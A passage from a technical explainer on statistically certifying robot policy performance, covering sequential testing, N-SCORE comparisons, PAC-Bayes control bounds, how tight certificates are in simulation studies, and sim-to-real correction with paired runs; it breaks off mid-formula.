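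In the example, requiring all 95 bounds to be right, or allowing only one to be wrong, would far exceed the available error probability. Allowing two to be wrong gives K = 93 and ε = 19.3%. The company can therefore state with 95% confidence that, at about 81% or more of the city's sites, the robot succeeds in at least 80% of deliveries.

Most of the gap between 81% and 89.8% comes from dividing the error probability by 101. A company that committed to K = 93 before testing could skip the division and certify about 87%, although it would get no useful result if more than seven sites fell short.

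The theorem applies to a value of B fixed in advance. Schnitzer and colleagues plot the certified share for every possible B to show the trade-off, but a company that picks the most favourable point after seeing the curve can no longer claim the stated confidence. They tested only in simulation, on a grid world, two running robots whose mass and size varied, and a robot navigating between coloured zones. In every case the certified level stayed below a reference value estimated from 10 million trajectories.

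### Stopping when the results look good

So far the number of runs has been fixed beforehand. Suppose instead that the testers compute the Clopper–Pearson bound after every delivery and stop as soon as it falls below 5%. They can stop after 59 sites if there are no failures, after 93 if there is one, after 124 if there are two, and so on.

Each of these bounds would be a valid 95% bound if the testers had planned to stop at that point. But checking repeatedly gives a poor robot several chances to pass. If the true failure rate is just over 5%, the robot passes a fixed test of 200 sites about 2.6% of the time. If the testers check after every delivery, it passes by the 200th site about 12% of the time, and that probability keeps rising if they continue.

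A confidence sequence removes the problem by giving a bound after each run, with at least 95% probability that all the bounds hold simultaneously. The testers can therefore check the results whenever they like and stop for any reason. The betting method produces a confidence sequence directly, because Ville's inequality applies to all rounds of the game at once.

To test whether the failure rate is at least 5%, the testers could bet as though the true rate were 2%. Each success then multiplies their money by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. They can accept the robot as soon as the money reaches 20. After 4 failures in 200 deliveries, the money is only about 11, so the robot has not yet passed, although the same results would pass a fixed test. If the next 19 deliveries all succeed, it passes at the 219th.

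A robot that never failed would pass a sequential test after 97 deliveries, compared with 59 in a test fixed at 59 deliveries in advance. Sequential testing therefore takes more runs in some cases, but the testers can stop early with a very good robot and continue with a borderline one without losing the 95% confidence.

### Testing many versions and retuning

Selecting among versions of a policy causes a similar loss. Suppose 20 versions each have a true failure rate of just over 5% across sites, and testers run each version at a separate set of 200 sites. Each version has a 2.6% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 41%.

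If the company divides the 5% error probability among the versions, as described earlier, a winner that fails at 4 of 200 sites has a bound of about 6.6%. The company can instead use half of the sites to choose a version and the other half to certify it. If the chosen version fails at 2 of the 100 fresh sites, its bound is about 6.2%. This bound does not depend on how many versions the company tried, so splitting the sites becomes more attractive as that number grows. A version that won by luck will probably do worse on the fresh sites, which will raise its bound.

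Retuning on the test sites is harder to correct for. Suppose the engineers study the four failures, adjust the policy and send it back to the same 200 sites, where it now succeeds every time. Clopper–Pearson would give a bound of 1.5% for 0 failures in 200, but the bound is not valid here. The engineers may have fixed a general weakness or only improved how the robot handles four particular kerbs. The company cannot correct the bound by dividing the error probability by the number of versions, because the engineers might have made any of countless other changes if the robot had failed at other sites.

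The simplest remedy is to test the revised policy at newly drawn sites. If the company plans to repeat this until some version passes, it should also divide the error probability among the tests. It could allow 2.5% for the first test and halve the allowance for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

### Comparing two policies with N-SCORE

The betting approach can also decide which of two policies is better. Snyder and colleagues call their version N-SCORE. The testers run the old and the new policy in pairs and record scores r₀ and r₁ between 0 and 1. They start with X₀ = 1 and update it after each pair:

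Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ × (1 + ξₙ₋₁(r₁,ₙ − r₀,ₙ)).

The weight ξ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend only on earlier pairs. If ξ is 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.8 while the other scores 0.5, X grows by 15%. The testers declare the new policy better if X reaches 20 and stop without a decision if they run out of trials first. If the new policy is no better on average, X cannot grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 20 in at most 5% of tests. N-SCORE estimates the two score distributions from the results so far and picks the ξ that should make X grow fastest.

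Snyder and colleagues write their formal theorem with the condition reversed, as the probability that the new policy is no better given that the test has declared it better. Their proof does not support that reading. Interpreting the result this way is the same mistake as treating a certificate's 95% as the probability that one particular bound is true.

The savings from partial credit mentioned earlier come from their analysis of LBM 1.0, an existing study of robot manipulation. They compared two policies, one pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned, the other trained from scratch on a single task. The comparison covered five tasks in simulation, with up to 200 rollouts per policy, and five on real robots, with up to 50.

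| Method and score | Simulated rollouts | Real rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test, full budget | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, pass/fail | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, partial credit | 604 | 260 |

STEP is an earlier sequential test for pass/fail scores. N-SCORE used 70% fewer rollouts than the fixed test in simulation and 43% fewer on real robots. These savings depend on the size of the fixed test, which Snyder and colleagues call arbitrary for the real robots. On one simulated task, N-SCORE needed 10 rollouts per policy, so a smaller fixed test might also have settled that comparison. On another, it used all 200 without reaching a decision.

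The older betting method did almost as well in simulation and slightly better on real robots, so most of the saving on these tasks came from stopping early and giving partial credit. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on 3,000 pairs of artificial score distributions, where it reached a decision after 207 trials on average, compared with 247 for the older method. Snyder and colleagues also compared four policies using real-world trials from RoboArena, a crowdsourced benchmark, and divided a total error probability of 5% among the comparisons. N-SCORE separated all four policies using 1,419 trials, while the older method used 1,881 and could not separate two of them.

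N-SCORE shows which policy has the higher average score, but not how high either average is. Vincent and colleagues raise the same objection to standard comparison tests, because the better of two policies may still be too poor to use. If the delivery company also wants a failure-rate certificate for the winner, it can run a confidence sequence on the same trials and split the 5% error probability between the comparison and the certificate.

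## Training a policy and bounding it on the same environments

A company with few sites would prefer to train on all of them and still have a valid bound. PAC-Bayes control allows this, but its bound includes a penalty for moving away from the starting mixture of policies.

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory for guarantees that hold with high probability, up to a small error. Anirudha Majumdar and Max Goldstein introduced the robotics version in 2018. Majumdar and colleagues later extended it to neural networks that grasp objects, to random disturbances, and to limited changes in the environment distribution.

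### Environments as data points

PAC-Bayes bounds already existed for classifiers, such as programs that label photographs. Majumdar and colleagues showed that robot control fits the same mathematical form.

| Classification | Robot control |
|---|---|
| Photograph | Environment |
| Classifier | Policy, together with the robot's physics and sensors |
| Predicted label | Rollout |
| Loss (the penalty for a wrong label) | Cost |

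A rollout may contain hundreds of steps, each depending on the last, but it produces one cost and counts as one data point. The theorem therefore needs no assumptions about the robot's dynamics or cameras. It requires only that the environments are i.i.d. and that the cost lies between 0 and 1.

### The bound

The bound applies to a random mixture of policies, meaning a probability distribution from which the robot draws a policy before each rollout. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments, every mixture P satisfies

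C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

- C_D(P) is the true cost, averaged over new environments and over policies drawn from P.
- C_S(P) is the training cost, the same average over the N training environments.
- P₀ is the prior, a mixture that the company fixes before seeing those environments. P is the trained mixture, or posterior.
- KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P/P₀) over policies drawn from P. It is zero if training leaves the mixture unchanged, and it grows as P puts weight on policies that were unlikely under P₀.

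The reason for the penalty is easiest to see in the proof. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) sets out the steps that most such proofs share.

1. Take one policy chosen before the data. Its training cost is usually close to its true cost. Using the kl measure from the Bernoulli-KL bound, the quantity exp(N × kl(training cost, true cost)) averages at most 2√N over repeated draws of the environments.
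2. The same limit applies to the average over the prior, because nobody used the environments to choose it. That average therefore exceeds 2√N/δ with probability at most δ.
3. Training may favour policies that were merely lucky in these environments. A general inequality limits the damage: for any function f, the average of f under P is at most KL(P‖P₀) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P₀.
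4. Setting f to N × kl(training cost, true cost) gives

kl(C_S(P), C_D(P)) ≤ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / N.

The largest C_D(P) that satisfies this inequality is the KL-inverse bound. The square-root formula above is a looser version of it, just as Hoeffding's bound is a looser version of the Bernoulli-KL bound.

This argument requires only that the prior be independent of the training environments, not that it be correct. A poor prior makes the bound looser, but, unlike in a Bayesian analysis, the bound remains valid at the stated confidence.

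### An example with 50 policies

Suppose the delivery company has scanned 1,000 randomly drawn sites into a simulator and has 50 versions of its policy. It gives each version a prior weight of 1/50. After running them all, it puts all the weight on one version, which fails at 80 of the 1,000 sites, so the training cost is 0.08. The company sets δ at 0.01.

The chosen version's weight has risen from 1/50 to 1, so the divergence is ln 50, or 3.91. The other term is ln(2√1000/0.01), or 8.75, and the two add up to 12.66. The square-root formula gives

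0.08 + √(12.66/2000) = 0.160.

For the tighter form, the company finds the largest c for which kl(0.08, c) is at most 12.66/1000. The answer is 0.130, so with 99% confidence, the version fails at no more than about 13.0% of sites like these.

A different prior would change this figure only slightly. If the company had given half the prior weight to a favourite version and divided the rest equally among the others, the bound would be 12.3% if it then chose the favourite and 13.2% if it chose another version with the same training cost.

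For a list of only 50 policies, dividing the 1% error probability by 50 and computing an exact Clopper–Pearson bound gives a tighter result than PAC-Bayes, about 11.5%. Both methods account for the 50 candidates, but PAC-Bayes also includes a factor of 2√N, about 63 here, which loosens the bound as much as having 63 times as many candidates would. PAC-Bayes is more useful when there are too many policies to list.

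The next table varies only the divergence, keeping the training cost at 0.08, with 1,000 environments and 99% confidence. The rows for network weights assume that training moves each weight's mean by one prior standard deviation and leaves its spread unchanged, which adds ½ to the divergence for each weight.

| Change from the prior | KL(P‖P₀) | Square-root bound | KL-inverse bound |
|---|---|---|---|
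| None | 0 | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| All weight on one of 50 policies | 3.9 | 16.0% | 13.0% |
| 100 network weights moved | 50 | 25.1% | 20.5% |
| 400 network weights moved | 200 | 40.3% | 35.6% |
| 2,000 network weights moved | 1,000 | 79.0% | 74.7% |

The number of weights in a network doesn't by itself determine the penalty. Weights that training leaves alone add nothing.

### Training with a finite list of policies

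Majumdar and colleagues tested this case with 50 steering rules for a simulated wheeled robot that had to avoid cylinders. Each rule turned the robot away from nearby obstacles, and the rules differed in two settings.

The program first runs every policy in every training environment and records the costs in a table. With 50 policies and 1,000 environments, this takes 50,000 rollouts, or about eight minutes at the reported 0.01 seconds per rollout. The program then looks for the mixture of policies with the lowest square-root bound. When the size of the square-root term is fixed, this problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best mixture. The program solves the problem for 100 sizes and keeps the best result. Finally, it computes the tighter KL-inverse bound for that mixture.

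The best mixture multiplies each policy's prior weight by a factor that falls exponentially with its training cost. It usually spreads the weight over several good policies, which reduces the divergence. If ten of the company's 50 versions each had a training cost of 0.08 and shared the weight equally, the divergence would fall from ln 50 to ln 5 and the bound from 13.0% to 12.5%.

### Training a neural network

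For a neural network, Majumdar and colleagues give each trainable weight a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. Training adjusts these numbers instead of the weights themselves. If the prior has means m₀ and variances s₀, and the trained mixture has m and s, the divergence is

KL = ½ × the sum over all weights of [s/s₀ + (m − m₀)²/s₀ − 1 + ln(s₀/s)].

At each step, the program draws a random set of weights, estimates how small changes to their means and variances would affect the bound, and adjusts the means and variances in the direction that lowers it. This is difficult with pass/fail costs because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no outcomes, so it doesn't show which direction is better.

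During training, the researchers therefore use a surrogate cost that changes smoothly. For obstacle avoidance, it depends on the robot's closest distance to an obstacle. For grasping, it measures how far the network's grasp is from a target grasp. They choose the target by trying 750 grasps on each training object and keeping the successful one that tolerates the largest error in wrist angle. A crude surrogate doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the bound holds for every mixture, however training found it. They compute the final bound from the original pass/fail cost.

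That calculation needs the average cost over infinitely many possible networks. The program estimates it by drawing L networks from the trained mixture and running each one in every training environment. An additional Bernoulli-KL bound, with error probability δ′, allows for the sampling error:

C_S(P) ≤ the largest c for which kl(estimated cost, c) ≤ ln(2/δ′)/L.

The program puts this upper limit into the PAC-Bayes bound in place of the training cost, and the overall confidence becomes 1 − δ − δ′. Majumdar and colleagues use 0.009 for δ and 0.001 for δ′, which gives 99% confidence.

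Sampling more networks can considerably lower the upper limit on the training cost. If the estimated cost is 8%, the limit is 11.8% with 1,000 networks and 8.6% with 30,000. The researchers used 1,000 networks for grasping, which required two million simulated grasps across 2,000 training objects. They suspect that more networks would have tightened the result.

The same sampling can handle random disturbances such as wind. Each rollout draws a disturbance as well as a network. The disturbances have the same distribution before and after training, so they add nothing to the divergence. However, the program must be able to sample them, and they must be independent of the network's weights.

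### Where the method is awkward

A bound on a mixture's average failure rate can hold even if some of its policies are very bad. Suppose 87% of the weight is on policies that never fail and 13% is on policies that always fail. A 13% bound holds for this mixture. If the company draws a new policy for every delivery, about 13% of deliveries fail. If it draws one policy and installs it permanently on every robot, there is a 13% chance that every delivery fails.

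The 50-policy example avoids this problem because it puts all the probability on one policy. A normal distribution over a neural network's weights cannot be narrowed to a single network, because the divergence becomes infinite as the variances shrink to zero. Majumdar and colleagues suggest adapting methods that turn a mixture into a single predictor by majority vote, but leave this for future work. Meanwhile, the company could draw one network and test it at fresh sites.

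*PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) uses network designs that keep the controlled system stable for any choice of weights, including weights drawn at random. Stability rules out some severe failures, but a stable robot can still miss its goal.

The limit on cost can also be a problem when the cost is not naturally pass/fail. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) argues that such a limit is often unsuitable in control because the worst possible controller determines it. A random controller might let an error grow enormously, and a limit large enough to cover that error would make the bound useless for ordinary controllers.

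Finally, the company must be able to run any candidate policy in any training environment. A log of past deliveries is not enough because it records only what happened under the old policy. Repeating real deliveries would be slow, and the sites might change between attempts. Majumdar and colleagues suggest running policies on hardware for tasks such as grasping, where a failed attempt is not dangerous, but they trained their own policies in simulation. The bound then applies to simulated environments, and extending it to real ones requires further evidence about the simulator.

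### Learning a better prior

A prior close to good policies would help, since most of the penalty can come from the distance moved from the prior. Majumdar and colleagues used simple priors. For obstacle avoidance, they centred the prior on a hand-designed steering rule, and for grasping, they started near weights that aim the grasp at the middle of the object.

Later work learned the prior. *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (2020) used evolutionary strategies, a form of trial-and-error search, to train a prior for robots that choose among pre-computed movements from depth images. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, learned a prior from human demonstrations.

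In the imitation method, a network first learns from demonstrations to represent different ways of doing a task, such as grasping different parts of a mug's rim, as a short list of numbers. The researchers then freeze the network and use fresh environments to train only the distribution of those numbers. This keeps the divergence small because only a few parameters can change. The demonstrations can come from a different environment distribution because they affect only the prior.

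Without separate demonstrations, the company can split its training sites, using one part to learn the prior and the rest to train the final mixture and compute the bound. N in the formula is then only the number of sites in the second part. Suppose a network has a training cost of 0.08 and a divergence of 50, which gives a bound of 20.5% with all 1,000 sites. If using 500 sites for the prior reduces the divergence to 5, the bound falls to 15.8%, but if the divergence falls only to 25, the bound rises to 21.5%.

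The split also discards information, because the bound does not count a prior's good performance on 500 earlier sites as evidence. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) compares this to a leak, because each new round of training loses the confidence gained in the previous one.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, recover some of it by splitting the cost instead. If P₁ is the learned prior and P₂ the final mixture, then

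cost(P₂) = [cost(P₂) − κ × cost(P₁)] + κ × cost(P₁),

where κ is a number such as ½, chosen without looking at the second part of the data. The program bounds the cost of P₁ using all the data, including the sites that produced it. This is legitimate because P₁ is itself a posterior relative to the original prior. The program then bounds the difference in brackets on the second part alone, with P₁ as the prior. The difference often varies less than the cost itself, since the two mixtures tend to fail on the same examples. Applying the same split to P₁ gives a chain of any length.

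On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, an ordinary half-and-half split of the data gave an error bound of 40.8%, and eight recursive steps gave 15.8%. In the last step, the difference between the new error and half the previous error had a bound of 7.4 percentage points, and half of the previous 16.6% bound added another 8.3.

In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to simulated walking and running robots. They trained a policy, froze it and recorded 100 episodes. They then trained a chain of networks to predict the policy's discounted return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting less. For the six-step version, they split the episodes into groups of 3, 4, 6, 12, 25 and 50.

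The certificate bounds the squared error of these predictions, not the robot's success rate or return. A robot that always falls over after two seconds would be easy to predict, so it could receive a very low error bound.

The confidence level is also doubtful, because the bound assumes i.i.d. data. The networks learn from many moments in each episode, and neighbouring moments are highly correlated. Tasdighi and colleagues keep only every third or fifth moment, which reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it. Treating the remaining moments as independent has the same effect as counting ten runs at one site as ten independent trials.

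Recursion also doesn't clearly help with so little data. In the detailed results, a half-and-half split gave a tighter full bound than six-step recursion for 55 of the 75 policies, although the main text describes deeper recursion as generally giving the tightest bounds. With few episodes, the early bounds in the chain can be very loose, and half of each one carries over to the next.

### Dependent steps within an episode

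*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (Sun, Bilaloglu et al., 2026) notes that robot data are rarely i.i.d., because each movement limits where the robot can be next. It reviews ways to plan movements so that the collected data are less correlated. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin et al., 2026) instead uses a bound that accounts for the dependence.

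They use the mixing time τ, roughly the number of steps before the robot's state no longer depends noticeably on where it started. For T independent episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and R and a discount factor γ, the penalty on the average discounted return is

√[R²(1 − γ^(2H)) / (T(1 − γ²)) × τ × (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(√2/δ))].

The proof first bounds how much changing one step can alter the estimated return. It then applies a concentration inequality for Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The data may come from an older policy, so the estimate weights each episode by how likely the new policy would have been to produce it. Capping large weights makes the certificate more conservative but keeps it valid.

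Whether the new bound improves on treating each episode as one data point depends on τ. Suppose the maximum reward per step is 1 and γ is 0.99, so the discounted return is at most 100. Suppose also that the divergence is 10 and the company has 100 long episodes. At 95% confidence, the new bound's penalty is about 2.6 if τ is 1 and about 26 if τ is 100. The ordinary square-root bound, applied to whole episodes, has a penalty of about 28 and doesn't require a mixing time. In this example, the new bound is tighter only if τ is below about 120 steps.

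Zitouni and colleagues estimate τ from how quickly correlations in the rewards and robot states fade. If the estimate is too low, the bound is tighter than the data support, and δ does not account for that error. As a precaution, they keep the highest estimate so far. Their guarantee covers new episodes of the same simulated task with the same physics. It covers new buildings or objects only if the task draws new ones for each episode.

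### Choosing between PAC-Bayes and a separate test

In the 50-policy example, the company could choose a policy using 500 sites and test it on the other 500. If it failed at 40 of them, the same 8% failure rate, the exact bound at 99% confidence would be about 11.3%, compared with 13.0% from PAC-Bayes on all 1,000. The separate test would still give the better bound with up to 47 failures. The test also covers a single policy, requires only one run per test site, and works for policies the company cannot inspect or retrain.

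PAC-Bayes should have its best chance when data are scarce, because holding some out then harms training more. Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial classification problems with 30 to 60 data points, optimising the priors and the form of the bounds for those problems. PAC-Bayes was competitive with the Bernoulli-KL bound on held-out data, but the exact binomial bound on held-out data still gave better guarantees.

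PAC-Bayes is therefore seldom worth choosing for a tighter certificate, but its penalty can improve the policy by reducing overfitting to the training environments. In Majumdar and colleagues' grasping experiment, the network trained with the penalty succeeded on 82% of 1,000 new objects, compared with 78% for a similar network trained without it.

The method suits a company with a few hundred expensive scans of real buildings, a simulator that can run any policy in them, and a good prior from demonstrations or earlier robots. If the simulator can also generate unlimited new buildings from the distribution of interest, the company can instead train on as many as it likes and test the finished policy in buildings it was not trained on.

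## How close the bounds come to true performance

A bound can be valid but useless. Badithela and colleagues point out that the interval from 0 to 1 contains the true average score at any confidence level. Researchers need to know the true failure rate to measure how tight a bound is, so most of the evidence comes from simulators, where they can run a policy in 100,000 new environments and treat the observed failure rate as the true one.

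### Obstacle avoidance

The 2020 comparison by Majumdar and colleagues, which used their wheeled robot with 50 steering rules, is still the clearest. Each simulated environment held 20 to 40 cylinders, and any collision within five seconds counted as a failure. They trained a mixture of rules on 100, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 environments, computed a PAC-Bayes bound on its failure rate at 99% confidence, and estimated the true rate from 100,000 environments.

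The last two columns below give exact (Clopper–Pearson) bounds, also at 99% confidence, for a finished policy tested in fresh environments. Each bound is calculated as if the share of failures in the test were as close to the true rate as a whole number of failures allows.

| Environments (N) | True failure rate | PAC-Bayes bound | Exact bound, N fresh environments | Exact bound, N/2 fresh environments |
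|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.7% | 17.8% | 17.9% | 21.5% |
| 500 | 8.4% | 13.5% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 12.1% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.3% | 9.6% | 9.0% | 9.3% |

With 100 environments, the PAC-Bayes bound is about twice the true failure rate. With 10,000, it is 1.3 percentage points too high.

An exact test on N fresh environments gives a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes in three of the four rows, but a team that also trains on N environments needs 2N in total. If it has only N, it can train on half and test on the other half, as in the last column. Compared with that split, PAC-Bayes gives a tighter bound with 100 environments, about the same bound with 500 and 1,000, and a slightly looser one with 10,000. Training on half the data would probably have done little harm here, since the true failure rate hardly changed between 100 and 10,000 training environments.

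The result for 100 environments is partly luck. The PAC-Bayes formula can give 17.8% only if the mixture failed in at most 4.9% of its training environments, well below its true failure rate of 8.7%. Some of that difference is expected, because training favours rules that happened to do well in those environments. But if the training failure rate had been 8.7%, the bound would have been at least 23.6%. The exact bound also depends on luck. With 50 test environments, it would be 15.8% after two failures and 29.2% after seven.

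One draw at each sample size therefore cannot show which method is better for small samples. Foong and colleagues provide better evidence from many artificial classification tasks, where the exact bound on held-out data did better. They also cite an earlier comparison, on datasets of about 145 examples, in which held-out tests beat PAC-Bayes.

### Continuous policies, grasping and a drone

Majumdar and colleagues also trained a steering rule with ten adjustable numbers in place of the fixed list of 50. With 100 training environments, it had a guaranteed success rate of 77.6% and an actual one of about 92.5%. The mixture from the fixed list had a higher guarantee, 82.2%, but a lower actual rate, 91.3%, so choosing by the guarantee would have selected the slightly worse policy. If the ten-number policy had failed in 8 of 100 fresh environments, an exact test would have guaranteed a success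 rate of 83.4%.

For grasping, training on 2,000 objects gave a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% at 99% confidence, and the robot then picked up 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. If each attempt used a newly drawn network, those 1,000 results alone give a lower bound of 79.0% on the mixture's success rate at the same confidence, more than eight points above the original guarantee.

Some of the grasping gap comes from estimating the training failure rate with only 1,000 randomly drawn networks. The paper does not report that rate, but if it was also about 18%, drawing 30,000 networks would have raised the guarantee from 70.6% to about 75%.

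In the drone experiment, a policy trained in 1,000 simulated environments had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The team then flew a small drone among real obstacles inside a netted area, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 flights.

Twenty flights were too few to confirm the 88.6%, whatever their result. A drone with a true success rate of 75% would do at least as well as this one did about 9% of the time. Even 20 successes would give a 95% lower bound of only 86.1%, or 83.2% on the two-sided convention that *Physical AI* uses. If the drone's true success rate were 90%, showing that it exceeds 88.6% would take more than a thousand flights. The flights also did not test real sensing. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured.

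### Newer certificates for locomotion

Tasdighi and colleagues compared bounds with test errors for five simulated walking and running robots. They trained five policies per robot and saved each at three stages, which gave 75 policies. For each one, they computed certificates from 100 episodes and measured the error on another 100. These certificates bound the error in predicting a policy's return, not the policy's failure rate.

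The table shows the study's results on its normalised error scale, averaged over the five fully trained policies for each robot. The nominal confidence is 96.5%.

| Robot | Half-and-half split: test error | Half-and-half split: bound | Six-step recursion: test error | Six-step recursion: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.074 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.066 |
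| Hopper | 0.064 | 0.117 | 0.054 | 0.116 |
| Humanoid | 0.085 | 0.206 | 0.089 | 0.244 |
| Walker2d | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

The six-step bounds were between 1.6 and 2.8 times the test error, except for policies saved early in training, where they were much looser. For one early Hopper policy, the test error was 0.004 and the six-step bound was 1.629.

All 300 reported bounds, four for each policy, are above the corresponding test error, but each figure is an average over five repetitions and could hide individual bounds that were too low. The strong correlation between bounds and test errors is not evidence of tightness, although Tasdighi and colleagues also cite it as such, because a bound that was always ten times the error would correlate with it perfectly.

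Zitouni and colleagues plot their certificates against the average return in the same data used to compute them. The distance between the two curves equals the penalty, so the plots do not show how far the certificates are from the true return.

### Certified curves against 10 million trajectories

Schnitzer and colleagues certify the share of environments in which a policy reaches a required average performance. Their simplest check uses a corridor in which the robot must take five steps without slipping. If the probability of slipping is p at each step, the success rate is (1 − p)⁵, so they could calculate the true share for every required success rate. The share they certified from 250 corridors, with 1,000 runs in each, stayed slightly below the true share.

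For the larger simulations, the researchers estimated true performance from 10 million trajectories per environment family. They computed the certificates from far less data, ranging from 50 environments with 100 runs each to 200 environments with 1,000 runs each. They repeated the sampling ten times at 99% confidence and plotted the average certificate, which stayed below the estimated true performance throughout. They published the results as curves and did not tabulate the gaps between the two.

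The paper describes its certificates as particularly tight when the true share is high, but its formula caps the share it can certify, even for a perfect policy.

| Environments sampled | Highest share the method can certify | Highest share if each success rate were known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.9% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 88.2% | 95.5% |
| 200 | 92.9% | 97.7% |

The number of runs per environment sets a second limit. With a pass/fail score, 100 successes in 100 runs give a lower bound of 91.2% on the success rate, at the 99.99% confidence the study used for each environment. With 100 runs per environment, the method therefore cannot certify that any share of environments meets a 95% requirement, however many environments the testers sample.

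### Where the looseness comes from

Suppose a policy fails in 8.8% of the sampled environments. The table adds one source of looseness at a time.

| Calculation | 1,000 environments | 10,000 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Observed failure rate | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Exact bound, 95% confidence | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Exact bound, 99% confidence | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Bernoulli-KL bound, 99% confidence | 11.8% | 9.7% |
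| PAC-Bayes, mixture unchanged by training | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| PAC-Bayes, all weight moved to one of 50 policies | 14.0% | 10.4% |
| The same, with the square-root formula | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The margin between the bound and the observed failure rate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of environments, so halving it takes four times as many environments. When no failures are observed, the bound shrinks faster, and four times as many environments cut it to about a quarter.

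Raising the confidence level loosens the bound only modestly. With 1,000 environments, the bound loosens by 0.7 points from 95% to 99% confidence, and by another 0.8 from 99% to 99.9%.

**Training on the same data.** PAC-Bayes divides its penalty by the number of environments. If the divergence stays the same, quadrupling the data also halves the margin. But training on more data may move the mixture further from the prior, which increases the divergence and slows the improvement.

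With 1,000 environments, the 2√N term leaves the PAC-Bayes bound in the table 1.2 points above the Bernoulli-KL bound, even when training changes nothing. Foong and colleagues say the question of whether this term can be removed dates back to 2002. They also show that the standard proof cannot produce a bound as tight as the exact binomial one, whatever function it uses to compare training cost with true cost.

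**Worst-case inequalities.** At a true rate of 8.8%, the margin from Hoeffding's bound or the square-root formula becomes about 1.8 times as wide as the Bernoulli-KL margin as the sample grows. Collecting more data shrinks both margins but leaves that ratio in place. Switching to the Bernoulli-KL formula removes the excess width without more data.

Splitting an error budget among more bounds makes each one looser. Schnitzer and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that learns a model of the robot's world and divides the error budget among all the model's transitions. On a larger grid, which has more transitions, the earlier method's guarantees became much looser, while their own method's guarantees stayed about as close to true performance as before.

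### Checking calibration in a simulator

Finding that a bound lies above the true value once, or in four rows of a table, is weak evidence that the procedure is calibrated. A procedure whose bounds held only half the time would still pass four independent comparisons about 6% of the time. Testing the confidence level requires repeating the whole procedure many times.

For the delivery robot, the company could do this as follows.

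1. Build a simulator that draws sites at random, and measure the policy's failure rate over perhaps 100,000 of them.
2. Draw 200 new sites, run the policy once at each, and compute the 95% bound with the same program that will produce the real certificate.
3. Repeat the second step 1,000 times and count how many bounds fall below the measured failure rate.
4. Do the same with easier and harder sites, because the chance of a false bound depends on the true rate.

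A procedure that was wrong exactly 5% of the time would usually produce between 36 and 64 false bounds in 1,000 repetitions. A much higher count would indicate a fault. The exact bound should often produce fewer, about 26 if the true failure rate is 5%. The company should also record the average distance between the bound and the true failure rate, since a program that always reported a useless bound of 100% would never be wrong.

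With PAC-Bayes, each repetition must include the training, and each trained mixture has its own true failure rate. This is manageable for a short list of policies. At 0.01 seconds per rollout, running all 50 of Majumdar and colleagues' policies in 100,000 environments would take about 14 hours on a single processor. The true failure rate of any mixture is then a weighted average of the 50 results. A neural network needs retraining and a new large test in every repetition, which takes far more computation.

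Such a check tests the formula and code under the simulator's sampling rule, but it cannot show that the company's real sites are a random sample of the city. If the testers favour sites near the depot, the real certificate may be badly wrong even though the bounds held 97% of the time in simulation.

The company can simulate sampling mistakes, but only those it already suspects, such as counting ten runs at each of 20 sites as 200 independent trials.

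Records from later use check the sampling more directly. Suppose the robot's certificate gave a bound of 4.5%, but the robot later fails at 700 of its first 10,000 new sites. A robot with a true failure rate of 7% would fail at four or fewer of 200 random sites only about 0.14% of the time. Bad luck in the test therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, and the company should look for a biased choice of test sites or a change in conditions since the test.

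## Adding simulated trials to real ones

Once a simulator exists, the company could easily run its policy through a million simulated deliveries. If the policy fails in 20,000 of them, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate in the simulator is about 2.02%. This bound doesn't cover real deliveries. If the simulated sites have no high steps at the entrance, the real robot might fail at 6% of sites, and another million simulated runs would not reveal it.

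The company could add an allowance for the gap between simulation and reality. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, object to an earlier method of this kind because its bound is valid only if the assumed gap is correct, and a cautious assumption makes the bound loose. The company could instead measure the gap by running the robot at some sites both in simulation and in reality.

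### Correcting the simulator with paired runs

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, combines many cheap predictions with a few true measurements. Badithela and colleagues apply it to robots in a method called SureSim:

1. Draw n + N environments at random from the environment distribution.
2. Rebuild each one in simulation and run the policy there.
3. Pick n of them at random and run the policy there on real hardware too.
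4. Add the average real-minus-simulated difference to the average simulated score.

If Yᵢ is the real score in environment i and fᵢ is the simulated score, the estimate of mean real performance is

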